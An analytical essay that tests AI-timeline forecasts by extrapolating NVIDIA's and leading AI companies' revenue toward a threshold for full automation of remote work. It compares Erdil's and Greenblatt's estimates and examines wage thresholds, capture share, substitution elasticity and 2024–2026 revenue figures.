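# Can Trend Data on Remote-Work Automation Tell Us Whether AI Timelines Are Short or Long?

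## The disagreement and the method used to test it

Remote work, or remotable work, is work that a person can do entirely at a computer, from anywhere. It includes programming, bookkeeping, translation, most design and much management. Remote work is fully automated when AI can do essentially all of it as well as the people now paid to do it. Forecasters like this milestone because it doesn't require robots but still covers a large share of wages in rich countries. Their predicted dates for it differ by decades. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that some people in the industry expect superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, as early as 2028, while others think it is 15, 20 or 25 years away.

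One way to test such views is to extrapolate a quantity that people already measure, such as AI companies' revenue, until it reaches a level that would represent full automation. The calculation is simple, but it is hard to choose the inputs and to know whether the resulting date applies to the event the forecasters are arguing about.

### What a timeline is a timeline of

A forecaster's timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a milestone. People usually summarise it by its median, the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. For example, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of existing by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The distribution has a long tail after 2045. The scenario he finds most likely puts the milestone in 2031, three years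 before his median.

The gap between two median dates can also differ from the median gap between the events. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode of summer 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a median of around 2030 or 2031 for the full automation of AI research and development, and around 2033 for AI that beats every human on the job. He added that if he saw AI research fully automated, he would expect the wider milestone probably within a year. These forecasts are consistent. For example, if there are three equally likely futures, AI research might be automated in 2028, 2030 and 2036, and the wider milestone reached in 2029, 2033 and 2037 respectively. The median dates are then 2030 and 2033, three years apart, but the median gap is one year.

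A date also means little unless we know which event it refers to. *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023) gives three researchers' median estimates of how long it would take until AI could automate 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave 4 years; Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave 13; and Ege Erdil, then at the research institute Epoch AI, gave 40. They had agreed on the wording of the milestone, so different definitions can't explain the tenfold spread.

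Elsewhere, differing definitions do explain some of the disagreement. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in 2025 when there would be a drop-in replacement for a remote worker, Erdil answered "around 2045" and specified that he meant everything a person can do remotely. His colleague Tamay Besiroglu replied that his own answer depended on whether the question meant everything or most things. The last few percent of tasks may well be the hardest, so forecasts for 90% of jobs and for all jobs can differ by years even if the forecasters agree about AI. Definitions can also include cost. In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), FutureSearch compared forecasters on a milestone that requires AI to beat humans on quality, speed and cost together, and conceded that this definition only loosely fit some of the forecasters it included.

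### Three meanings of "automated"

Someone who says that AI will automate remote work by a given year may mean that AI will be able to do the work, that it will be doing the work, or that AI companies will be earning correspondingly large revenue. These could happen in different years.

Forecasters of AI capability tend to distinguish it from use. In an interview with Wiblin, Greenblatt specified that his probability of largely automating AI research within about four years was the probability that the capability would exist, "not necessarily being used". Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives it a 25% chance of lasting less than 3 years and a 50% chance of lasting less than 10. He compares AI to the personal computer, which he estimates took about 20 years to go from invaluable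 in most jobs to present in most jobs. He expects AI to spread faster, partly because a capable AI could do much of its own installation, work that once required an IT department. He allows that it might take longer, mainly because of regulation. In his most likely scenario, the capability arrives in 2031 and AI does more than half of jobs only by the late 2030s.

Forecasts of economic effects can also be later than forecasts of capability because nobody knows how large the effects would be. In a recorded conversation from early 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch, compared forecasts. Barnett gave a median of 10 to 15 years, perhaps less, for the capabilities he thought sufficient for economic growth of 30% a year, but about 20 years, perhaps slightly more, for the growth itself. He was only 70 to 80% sure that such growth would follow even given an affordable system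 as good as humans at everything.

Revenue can understate or overstate how much remote work AI has automated. If AI companies compete hard on price, their systems may do a great deal of work for little money. The companies may also earn large sums from services that employees never performed. And while a company keeps its best system for its own research, that system brings in no sales revenue, however capable it is.

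The difference between what AI can do and how much it is used matters especially for Erdil's argument, because he describes full automation as a capability but dates it by revenue, which rises only when customers pay. If use lags capability by several years, revenue could take eight years to reach the level he associates with full automation even if AI could do the work in five.

### The two positions

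Erdil (2025) argues for long timelines in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, which Epoch's newsletter published in April 2025. By then he had left Epoch, and he and Besiroglu were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. His median estimate for full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it around a 30% chance of happening within 10. He reasoned that a naive extrapolation, which extends revenue at its present percentage growth rate, gives around eight years, but he saw plenty of reasons for growth to slow and few for it to speed up.

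Greenblatt replied that the same kind of extrapolation could just as well give a little over four years, if one extrapolated AI companies' revenue and assumed that they keep only part of the value they create. He thinks this makes timelines under four years plausible, though not more likely than not. He also said that he does not think revenue extrapolation is a great way to forecast.

Erdil and Greenblatt are closer than "decades against years" suggests. Erdil puts almost a third of his probability within ten years, and Greenblatt thought revenue growth was more likely to slow than to hold steady or speed up. Much of their disagreement is about how much probability to put on the next few years, which a median doesn't show.

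Erdil told Barnett that his median estimate for AI that could do any job people could in principle do remotely had already fallen, from 40 years in 2023 to about 30. Revenue was the evidence that changed his mind most. In 2023 he had thought the leading AI companies might take ten years to reach $30 billion or $100 billion a year, but by early 2025 he expected them to do so in 2028 or 2029. So the method had already shortened his timeline before he used it to argue for a long one. He did not explain in the essay how his estimate then went from 30 years to 20.

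FutureSearch found that most of the researchers it tracked moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, that several then moved them later during 2025, and that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026, including Kokotajlo, moved it earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. This is the milestone at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. These milestones are narrower than remote work as a whole, and an earlier date for coding does not by itself imply an earlier date for bookkeeping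 or management.

### The extrapolation formula

Erdil's complaint about short timelines began with a question: which trend are people extending? Nobody has a long series for the share of remote work that AI can do. He told Patel that no trend leads literally to full automation, and that extending the tiny share of the economy that AI has automated so far would give an answer in centuries, which he did not believe either. Forecasters therefore pick a stand-in, decide what level of it would signal full automation, and compute

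years to go = ln(threshold ÷ current level) ÷ growth rate

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from steady percentage growth. A quantity that starts at level L and grows at a continuous rate g stands at L × e^(gt) after t years; set that equal to the threshold, take logarithms of both sides, and solve for t.

The logarithm is there because growth of this kind multiplies. Suppose the threshold is a hundred times the current level. Six doublings multiply the level by 64 and seven by 128, so a hundredfold gap takes about 6.6 doublings. If the quantity doubles every year, that is 6.6 years; if it doubles every six months, 3.3. (The growth rate in the formula is the logarithm of the yearly multiple, so doubling every year means 0.69. Someone who enters 1.0 because revenue "grew 100%" will get 4.6 years and be two years out.)

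Mistakes in the inputs do not all cost the same. Starting from the hundredfold gap and yearly doubling, each row below changes one thing:

| Assumption | Years to go |
|---|---|
| Hundredfold gap, doubling every year | 6.6 |
| Threshold twice as high | 7.6 |
| Threshold ten times as high | 10.0 |
| Tripling every year instead of doubling | 4.2 |
| Growth rate half as large | 13.3 |

Doubling the revenue threshold for full automation adds one doubling time to the forecast, however far away the threshold was, while halving the growth rate doubles the entire time left. Using Erdil's threshold of $20 trillion a year instead of $2 trillion delays full automation by about three years if revenue doubles annually, and by about two if it triples. That difference matters, but it is far too small to produce a gap of decades by itself.

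The choice of series can be wrong before any of this arithmetic begins. Chip sales, AI companies' revenue and the share of jobs that AI completes measure different things, and some of them cannot grow at a constant percentage rate for long. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best AI agent completed 2.5% of a set of remote-work projects to the required standard. That share cannot exceed 100%, so the formula must fail at some point as the share rises, and it cannot be used to predict where.

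The growth rate depends on which period the forecaster measures. Wiblin's example is Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Over five and a half months to mid-2026, its revenue grew at a pace that would multiply it by 85 in a year, and in May its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a yearly figure) was $47 billion. World output is about $115 trillion, roughly 2,400 times as much. The formula gives ln(2,400) ÷ ln(85), or roughly 1.8 years, and Wiblin reports that the trend would carry Anthropic's revenue past world GDP in early 2028. He does not believe this forecast, and nobody should. The arithmetic is correct, but a rate measured over a few months of exceptional growth can't be assumed to hold while revenue grows 2,400-fold.

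Even a growth rate taken from a longer stretch of data has to hold all the way to the threshold. Erdil expects the rate to fall as revenue rises. The main reason to think it might rise instead is software-only acceleration, in which AI speeds up research on AI software so much that capabilities leap while the stock of computer chips barely grows. Greenblatt's median expectation is that AI systems matching the best human researchers would bring four or five years of progress in one year. Erdil gives about a 10% chance that a tenfold acceleration of this kind, lasting at least a few months, will happen within a decade. Past revenue is little help in deciding who is right, because the effect would become large only once AI could do most of the research, and all the data so far come from a period when human researchers set the pace. Revenue growth could look ordinary until shortly before it sped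 up, so the smoothness of the curve to date is weak evidence against a sudden acceleration and no evidence for one.

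## How much revenue would correspond to full automation

Erdil based his revenue threshold for full automation, about $20 trillion a year, on an estimate of what people worldwide now earn from remote work. This assumes that once AI does the work, its suppliers will collect roughly what the workers used to earn.

Erdil started from US data. Labour income is about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. Multiplying these shares gives 27.6% of GDP, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion for the world. Erdil then reduced this to $20 trillion, because jobs that people can do from home account for a smaller share of wages in most countries than in the US.

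### Which jobs count as remote

The 46% comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), in which Dingel and Neiman asked how much work could continue under pandemic restrictions. They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of almost 1,000 occupations that includes surveys of workers about their conditions and activities. They chose 15 conditions that would rule out working from home and excluded any occupation that met at least one. For example, they excluded an occupation if its average respondent used email less than once a month, if most respondents worked outdoors every day, or if handling and moving objects was very important to the job. They counted all other occupations as work that people could do entirely at home. These occupations made up 37% of US jobs, and 46% of wages because they pay better than average.

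The method fits a lockdown better than it fits AI, since a job that someone can do at home isn't always one they can do at a computer. The 15 conditions classify childcare workers, kindergarten teachers and couriers as able to work from home, and telephone operators and travel agents as unable to. Dingel and Neiman reversed all of these when they rated occupations by hand as a check. Occupations earning about 6% of US wages were excluded only because they involve working directly with the public. If AI could serve all of those customers by phone or chat, the remotable share of wages would rise from 46% to about 52%. But Dingel and Neiman call their estimate an upper bound, because they ignored anything that makes working from home difficult but not impossible. Treating schoolteachers as unable to work from home would lower the remotable share of jobs by about six percentage points.

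In an analysis for Epoch AI, Barnett looked at tasks instead of whole jobs. He had GPT-4o read the description of every task in O*NET and label it remote or not, then checked a small random sample himself. The model labelled 34% of tasks as remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three were all remote in 18%. So a lot of remote work is part of jobs that also require someone to be present. Barnett thinks his results differ from Dingel and Neiman's because the pandemic temporarily lowered people's standards for adequate remote service, while he was trying to predict what AI agents controlling a computer might soon do.

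If remote work earned 34% of wages instead of 46%, Erdil's $20 trillion would fall to about $15 trillion. If we counted only the 13% of occupations, and assumed they pay as much relative to other jobs as remote jobs do in Dingel and Neiman's data, the figure would fall to about $7 trillion. These conversions are rough because Barnett counted tasks and occupations, not their wages.

Estimates for other countries vary too. Holgersen, Jia and Svenkerud (2021), in *Who and how many can work from home?*, paid online workers to judge occupations from their task descriptions and estimated that 38% of Norwegian jobs could be done from home. For Germany, *Working from home for good?* gives 25% based on employers' reports, and cites earlier estimates of 29%, 37% and 56%. It suggests that employers may have used a narrower definition, counting only jobs that someone could do remotely for full days.

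Erdil's cut from $30 trillion to $20 trillion is a judgement. It leaves $12.6 trillion for remotable work outside the US. If labour's share of income is the same there as in the US, that is about 26% of wages, a little over half the US figure. This is consistent with Dingel and Neiman's finding that countries with less than a third of US income per head may have only half as many remotable jobs. But they also estimate that more than 40% of jobs in Britain and Sweden are remotable, about the same as in the US on the same data, and rich countries pay a large part of the world's wages. The cut may therefore be somewhat too deep. Undoing it would raise the threshold by only 50%, which is less than one doubling.

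### The capture share

Suppose a company pays translators $100,000 a year and then buys the same translations from an AI company for $10,000. The AI company has received 10% of the value of the work, and the rest goes to the buyer or the buyer's own customers. This fraction is the capture share, and it connects the value of automated work to revenue:

revenue threshold = value of the automated work × capture share

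Greenblatt accepted Erdil's $20 trillion as the value of the work but assumed that AI companies would keep about 10% of it, which gives a threshold of $2 trillion. In a related estimate, of when AI might account for a fifth of US GDP, he also considered that each dollar of AI revenue might go with only three or five dollars of value instead of ten. Applied to remote work, the choices give:

| Value per dollar of AI revenue | Capture share | Revenue threshold | Doublings below $20 trillion |
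|---|---|---|---|
| $1 (Erdil) | 100% | $20 trillion | 0 |
| $3 | 33% | $6.7 trillion | 1.6 |
| $5 | 20% | $4 trillion | 2.3 |
| $10 (Greenblatt) | 10% | $2 trillion | 3.3 |

This choice matters more than most disputes about which jobs are remote, and it is harder to settle with data. Greenblatt offered 10% as a plausible figure but did not derive it. He noted that the ratio of value to revenue could be lower because some AI sales displace other companies' sales without adding much value.

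*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how much cheaper AI will make a task. In the model, competition pushes the price of each task down to its cost. The three scenarios for 2030 assume that AI lowers this cost by about 26%, 36% or 55%, so a buyer would still pay between 45% and 74% of what the work used to cost, far more than Greenblatt's 10%. The paper also cites an estimate from conversations with Claude that implies a saving of about 80%. If prices followed that estimate, the capture share would be about 20%. These savings are for 2030, when none of the scenarios has AI doing all remote work, so we can't infer from them the price of AI's work at full automation.

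### Low revenue despite full automation

Competition could push the price of AI's work down to roughly the cost of running it, which could become low by Erdil's own projections. He estimated that if chips keep improving at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would in 20 years buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains, so matching the brains would cost roughly $1 trillion a year. This comparison is crude because he thinks it is unclear whether AI will use computing power more or less efficiently than people do. But if it is approximately right and competition keeps prices near cost, AI could do all remote work without suppliers ever collecting $20 trillion for it.

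Erdil has a reason to expect higher prices at first. Moravec's paradox is that the tasks people find easy, because evolution prepared us for them, are often the hardest for machines. Erdil estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the longer research tasks that AI agents had begun to do. He expects AI's advantage in speed and cost to keep shrinking as it takes on harder work. For the last remote tasks to be automated, AI might then cost about as much as the people who now do them. But the tasks automated earlier could have become very cheap by that point, and today's wage bill counts them at today's wages.

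A shortage of chips could also hold revenue down. Erdil estimated in 2025 that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent (the computing power of one NVIDIA H100 chip). This figure had stayed roughly constant since ChatGPT's release, although AI had become much more capable, and he saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise before AI automates the economy. At that rate, $20 trillion of revenue would need about 2 billion H100-equivalents, compared with the low millions that existed then. If someone built a system able to do any remote job while the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, revenue would be only $200 billion unless each chip earned more. Each chip probably would earn more, since customers would bid for scarce chips that could do the work of their most expensive staff, but nobody knows how much more.

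### High revenue before full automation

AI companies could also reach the threshold early by selling new services, such as tutoring for families who never hired a tutor. Barnett gives the example of textiles in industrial Britain, where machines made cloth much cheaper to produce and the industry became a larger share of the economy. If AI follows that pattern, revenue could pass today's remote wage bill while people still do many remote jobs.

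Meanwhile, people may move into new jobs. Drawing on earlier research, Korinek and colleagues report that from 1947 to 1987 the economy created new tasks for workers about as fast as machines took over old ones, and from 1987 to 2017 at about half that pace. Some of the new tasks created in response to AI would be remote. AI would have to learn those tasks too before it had automated all remote work, even if its sales had already passed the old wage bill.

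### Chip sales as a proxy

Erdil compared his threshold with NVIDIA's revenue rather than AI companies' revenue. NVIDIA publishes its accounts every quarter, which gives a long and reliable series, and its customers include large technology companies and other data-centre owners as well as AI developers. But its revenue measures what AI suppliers spend on equipment, while the threshold measures what customers would pay for finished work.

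Chip sales and AI revenue can differ widely. In 2024 buyers spent about $100 billion on NVIDIA's chips, while Erdil estimates that the whole AI industry earned only tens of billions of dollars a year, at the low end. Companies were buying chips to train new systems and to serve customers they hoped to have later. Measuring from chip sales therefore makes the revenue threshold for full automation look closer than measuring from AI revenue does.

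However, the threshold is probably too high for a chip seller. AI companies must also pay for electricity, buildings and staff, so if they spent $20 trillion a year on chips, their customers would have to pay them more than that, or investors would have to cover the difference. If chips took half of AI revenue, the matching threshold for chip sales would be $10 trillion. Too high a threshold makes Erdil's date too late, while the error at the starting end of his extrapolation makes it too early. There's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel exactly.

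In its August 2026 forecast, the AI Futures Project uses the leading AI developer's revenue instead of NVIDIA's. Although it is forecasting the narrower Automated Coder milestone, it still has to guess what level of revenue would correspond to it. It gives more weight to coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI help) than to revenue, partly because it finds the matching level of uplift easier to identify. It also warns that revenue depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company uses for customers instead of training.

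A threshold for a single occupation might be easier to interpret. In the discussion of its earlier update, the AI Futures Project suggested watching whether AI coding revenue was about to pass the combined income of all software engineers. Coding is a narrower market than all remote work, and we know roughly what engineers earn. The capture share would still matter, since AI could write nearly all code while the companies selling it charged a tenth of what engineers cost.

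### How abundance changes the value of the work

The calculation so far has used today's wages to value remote work. If AI made remote work a hundred times more plentiful, those wages would no longer reflect its value. That value would instead depend on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily remote work can replace in-person work.

When σ is below 1, the two kinds of work complement each other. More software and legal advice are of limited use without enough builders and nurses, so the price of remote work falls faster than its quantity grows, and total spending on it shrinks. The same happened to farming, which made up most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies but, after centuries of rising productivity, is only 1–2% of US GDP. When σ is above 1, buyers readily switch to whatever has become cheap, and total spending on it grows, as it did with British textiles.

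Barnett used a standard production function to work out the effect on output:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, and N is the amount of non-remote work. A is the general level of technology, and α sets the initial share of remote work, which Barnett took to be 34%. He also assumed that half of the displaced remote workers would move to non-remote jobs. The table applies his formula to a hundredfold increase in remote work, assuming each kind of work is paid according to what it adds to output.

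| σ | Output, as a multiple of today's | Remote work's share of income | Total payment for remote work, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | under 1% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 34% | 5.6 |
| 4 | 26 | 93% | 71 |
| 10 | 31 | 96% | 89 |

With σ at 0.5, AI nearly doubles the economy, yet the total payment for remote work falls by 96%. If the same happened worldwide, Erdil's $20 trillion would shrink to about $700 billion. With σ at 4 or more, the payment exceeds today's entire economy. These figures are not forecasts, because the formula assumes that σ stays constant while remote work multiplies a hundredfold, and nobody has data from anything like that. But the value of automated remote work could clearly end up far above or below today's wage bill.

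Barnett thinks σ is probably well above 1, partly because US GDP fell by only about 9% between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, when roughly a third of workers switched to remote work during the pandemic. Fitting his model to US data gave a σ of 12.9, though he warns against taking the number seriously. He allows that the economy may instead have coped because people could already do much of their in-person work remotely with little loss. He also looked at a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled labour replace each other. Most were between 1 and 3, but the true value may be nearer 4 after correcting for journals' preference for lower estimates. For his pessimistic case he used 0.5, a common value for substitution between food and other goods, which is low because goods such as furniture can't replace food for a starving person.

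Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 as their main value for the elasticity between individual tasks. Barnett's elasticity is between two broad kinds of work, so the numbers needn't agree. Korinek and colleagues also acknowledge that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

Revenue at full automation also depends on how much AI labour is available at that point. If AI at first supplies only about as much remote work as people do now, total payment could start near the old wage bill, whatever σ is, and move away from it as companies add more chips. So $20 trillion is easiest to defend as a threshold if capable AI arrives while chips are scarce, and much harder to defend if they are already plentiful.

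### Partial automation by 2030

Full automation is a demanding standard even compared with scenarios that economists call extreme. Korinek and colleagues describe three possible paths for the US to 2030 but don't assign them probabilities. For each path, they multiply the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of cases in which it is used. All three start from an estimate that AI performed about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. "Performed" includes work where AI helps a person, so the table also shows how much AI does alone.

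| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of cognitive work that AI performs | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Share of cognitive work that AI does alone | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

Cognitive work here means management, professional, sales and office occupations, which employ 62% of US workers. This group is much larger than Dingel and Neiman's 37% and includes nurses and doctors, so the percentages don't translate directly into shares of remote work.

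In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15% a year by 2030, and labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%. The difference goes to owners of capital, but the model doesn't separate AI chips from other machines and buildings, so it gives no figure for AI companies' revenue. People still do about half of today's cognitive work. A forecaster could therefore expect enormous economic effects by 2030 and still think full automation of remote work was years away.

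## From current revenue to a date

After choosing a revenue threshold, a forecaster needs only current revenue and its growth rate to calculate a date. Erdil took both numbers from NVIDIA, and Greenblatt took both from AI companies. Their naive extrapolations gave dates about three years apart.

### The two calculations of 2025

NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter to 26 January 2025, the latest figure available when Erdil wrote his essay. Four such quarters make $157 billion a year. His $20 trillion threshold is 127 times as much, so revenue that doubled every year would reach it in about seven years. Erdil estimated seven to eight years but didn't state the growth rate he used. Revenue in that quarter was 78% higher than a year earlier, and at that annual growth rate it would reach the threshold in 8.4 years. Revenue for the whole fiscal year was up 114%, which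 gives 6.4 years.

Greenblatt put AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year and assumed it would keep tripling each year. Reaching his $2 trillion threshold requires a hundredfold increase, which would take ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years. Counting from spring 2025 gives summer 2029, but Greenblatt wrote late 2029. The later date makes sense if $20 billion was the total for all of 2025, as in a related estimate of his, because the count then starts around the middle of the year.

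Greenblatt's threshold is a tenth of Erdil's, and his starting revenue is about an eighth of Erdil's, so their calculations require similar increases, 100-fold for Greenblatt and 127-fold for Erdil. If NVIDIA's revenue had been tripling every year, Erdil's calculation would have given 4.4 years instead of 7.0. By this calculation, the growth rate explains 2.6 of the 2.8 years between their estimates.

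It would be easy to conclude that the capture share hardly matters. But it matters a great deal if we change it without also changing the data series:

| Years to go, from 2025 | $20 trillion threshold (no capture adjustment) | $2 trillion threshold (10% capture share) |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA: $157 billion, doubling yearly | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| AI companies: $20 billion, tripling yearly | 6.3 | 4.2 |

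A 10% capture share makes the date 3.3 years earlier using NVIDIA's revenue and 2.1 years earlier using AI companies' revenue. When both series have the same threshold, their dates are less than nine months apart, because AI companies' revenue was growing faster but started lower. With the lower threshold, NVIDIA's revenue reaches it first. So by changing only the capture share, Erdil could have reached a shorter timeline than Greenblatt's, and Greenblatt could have reached one almost as long as Erdil's. Whether we attribute the gap between them to the growth rate or the capture share depends on what we hold fixed.

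### NVIDIA's revenue since the essay

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended 25 October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. Annualized, that is $463 billion, and the $20 trillion threshold is 43 times as large. At the same growth rate, revenue would reach the threshold in 5.3 years, in early 2032.

Seven years from January 2025 is also early 2032, so Erdil's naive extrapolation has held up well for 21 months. Growth averaged about 86% a year over the whole period, slightly less than doubling, but it was far from steady. The table below shows what the formula would have given at six points if a forecaster had used the growth over the previous year each time.

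| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth on the year | Naive date for $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $22.1 billion | 265% | Spring 2028 |
| January 2025 | $39.3 billion | 78% | Mid-2033 |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 62% | Early 2035 |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | 73% | Late 2033 |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 106% | Early 2032 |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 103% | Early 2032 |

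In early 2024, just after NVIDIA had more than tripled its quarterly revenue in a year, the formula gave a date of 2028. By November 2025, when NVIDIA reported growth of 62%, it gave 2035. Growth then rose to 73% in the next reported quarter and 106% by July, according to NVIDIA (2026), which brought the date forward to 2032. The threshold never changed, and revenue rose in every row. Nearly all of the movement in the date comes from changes in the growth rate, so anyone who quotes a single naive date from this series should say which year's growth it assumes.

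The company's own forecasts suggest slower growth. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), NVIDIA expects revenue to rise by 75% in its next fiscal year, which runs to January 2028. Using 75% instead of 103% in the formula moves the naive date from early 2032 to mid-2033. NVIDIA also expects about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, apparently a 12% rise on the quarter before. But that quarter is a week longer than usual, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. Multiplying the $130 billion by four to get a yearly figure would therefore overstate NVIDIA's revenue.

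### OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue

Most of the AI companies' revenue goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) adds the two companies' run rates together to remove the effect of customers switching between them. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. It multiplied by 3.1 in 2024 and by 4.7 in 2025, and its pace in the first part of 2026 would multiply it by 7.5 in a year.

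Greenblatt's trend would have put all AI companies together at about $86 billion by August 2026, so these two alone were ahead of it. If we start from $105 billion and keep his other assumptions, revenue reaches $2 trillion in 2.7 years, in spring 2029. That is roughly half a year earlier than the date he gave in 2025. Faster growth rates bring it closer still:

| Yearly growth from August 2026 | Reaches $2 trillion | Reaches $20 trillion |
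|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Greenblatt's assumption) | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| 4.7-fold (the rate in 2025) | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| 7.5-fold (the rate in early to mid-2026) | Early 2028 | Spring 2029 |

At the 2026 pace, revenue would reach Erdil's threshold, without a capture adjustment, at about the same time as it would reach Greenblatt's at the old pace. But that growth was already slowing. You and Bye note that the combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. They warn against taking such short-term calculations literally, because the amounts and dates in the underlying reports are uncertain.

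Some of the figures come from the companies and others from people who would not give their names:

| Figure | Amount | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue for first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | The company, in its prospectus |
| Anthropic, revenue for third quarter | About $17 billion | The company |
| Anthropic, run rate at end of July | $65 billion | Press reports |
| OpenAI, revenue for third quarter | $10 billion | One unnamed person |
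| OpenAI, annualised revenue in late September | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue at end of November | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

The first figure comes from the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, which Nolan (2026) covered for Fortune in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Both third-quarter figures are from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Together the companies took in about $27 billion in the quarter, which is an annual rate of $108 billion as of mid-August, the middle of the quarter. This agrees closely with the $105 billion that You and Bye estimated for Epoch from run rates.

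Anthropic's earlier run rates are also consistent with its accounts. Its third-quarter revenue was about 47% higher than its second-quarter revenue, which implies roughly $11.6 billion for the second quarter, or $46 billion a year. Wiblin quoted a run rate of $47 billion for May.

OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile. On 29 September, Mills reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story published in the Hindustan Times, gives $50 billion for the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave a similar figure for the end of September in an interview.

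The lower figure fits the quarterly revenue better. Revenue of $10 billion in three months is an average annual rate of $40 billion. With steady growth of nearly 50% a quarter, that rate would have reached about $49 billion by the end of September. To be near $70 billion, it would have had to jump in the last few weeks. Sales did surge after OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September, and OpenAI's measure includes a yearly projection of recent usage, so a few very good weeks might explain part of the difference. But $50 billion is the safer number.

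On that basis, OpenAI and Anthropic together were probably bringing in revenue at a rate of $120–130 billion a year at the end of September. The range is wide because Anthropic's revenue averaged $68 billion a year over the quarter, but steady growth would have taken it to about $82 billion by the quarter's end. If combined revenue triples each year, it reaches the $2 trillion threshold in spring 2029 from either end of the range.

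The choice of growth rate is less certain. Anthropic's revenue in the June quarter was almost 15 times what it had been a year before, an increase of 1,368%, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Its third-quarter growth of 47%, if sustained for four quarters, would multiply revenue by 4.7. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter and then barely rose in October and November. Anthropic told investors that its growth rate could decline, though the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it probably picked up again in the fourth quarter. Tripling every year is slower than either company's growth in the third quarter, but much faster than OpenAI's growth since.

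### Choosing between the series

Erdil preferred NVIDIA for its public accounts and broad customer base. That base is still broad. Tom's Hardware attributes $60.1 billion of NVIDIA's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue in the latest quarter to the largest cloud companies. The other $47.5 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier, came from AI cloud providers, industrial companies and other businesses. A fall in sales at a single AI developer would show up less sharply in NVIDIA's revenue than in a total for two companies.

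The advantage of public accounts has shrunk. Business Today's *US SEC launches probe into potential accounting issues at Nvidia* reports NVIDIA's announcement that its full quarterly filing would be weeks late because of a review by an independent board committee. The $115.8 billion therefore comes from a results announcement, not yet from a full filing. Two people briefed on the matter told Reuters that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining the company's accounting, though Business Standard's *US SEC's Nvidia probe focuses on potential accounting irregularities* notes that many such investigations end without enforcement action. Anthropic has sold shares to the public and will have to publish quarterly accounts too.

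An error in the level of NVIDIA's revenue would have little effect on the extrapolation. Removing a tenth of the company's latest revenue would move the naive date by less than two months if the growth rate stayed the same. It would matter more if NVIDIA had been helping customers to buy more each year, because that would inflate the growth rate. Critics of AI financing have raised this kind of concern. NVIDIA has backed cloud providers that buy its chips, and it has guaranteed payments on data centres that will use them.

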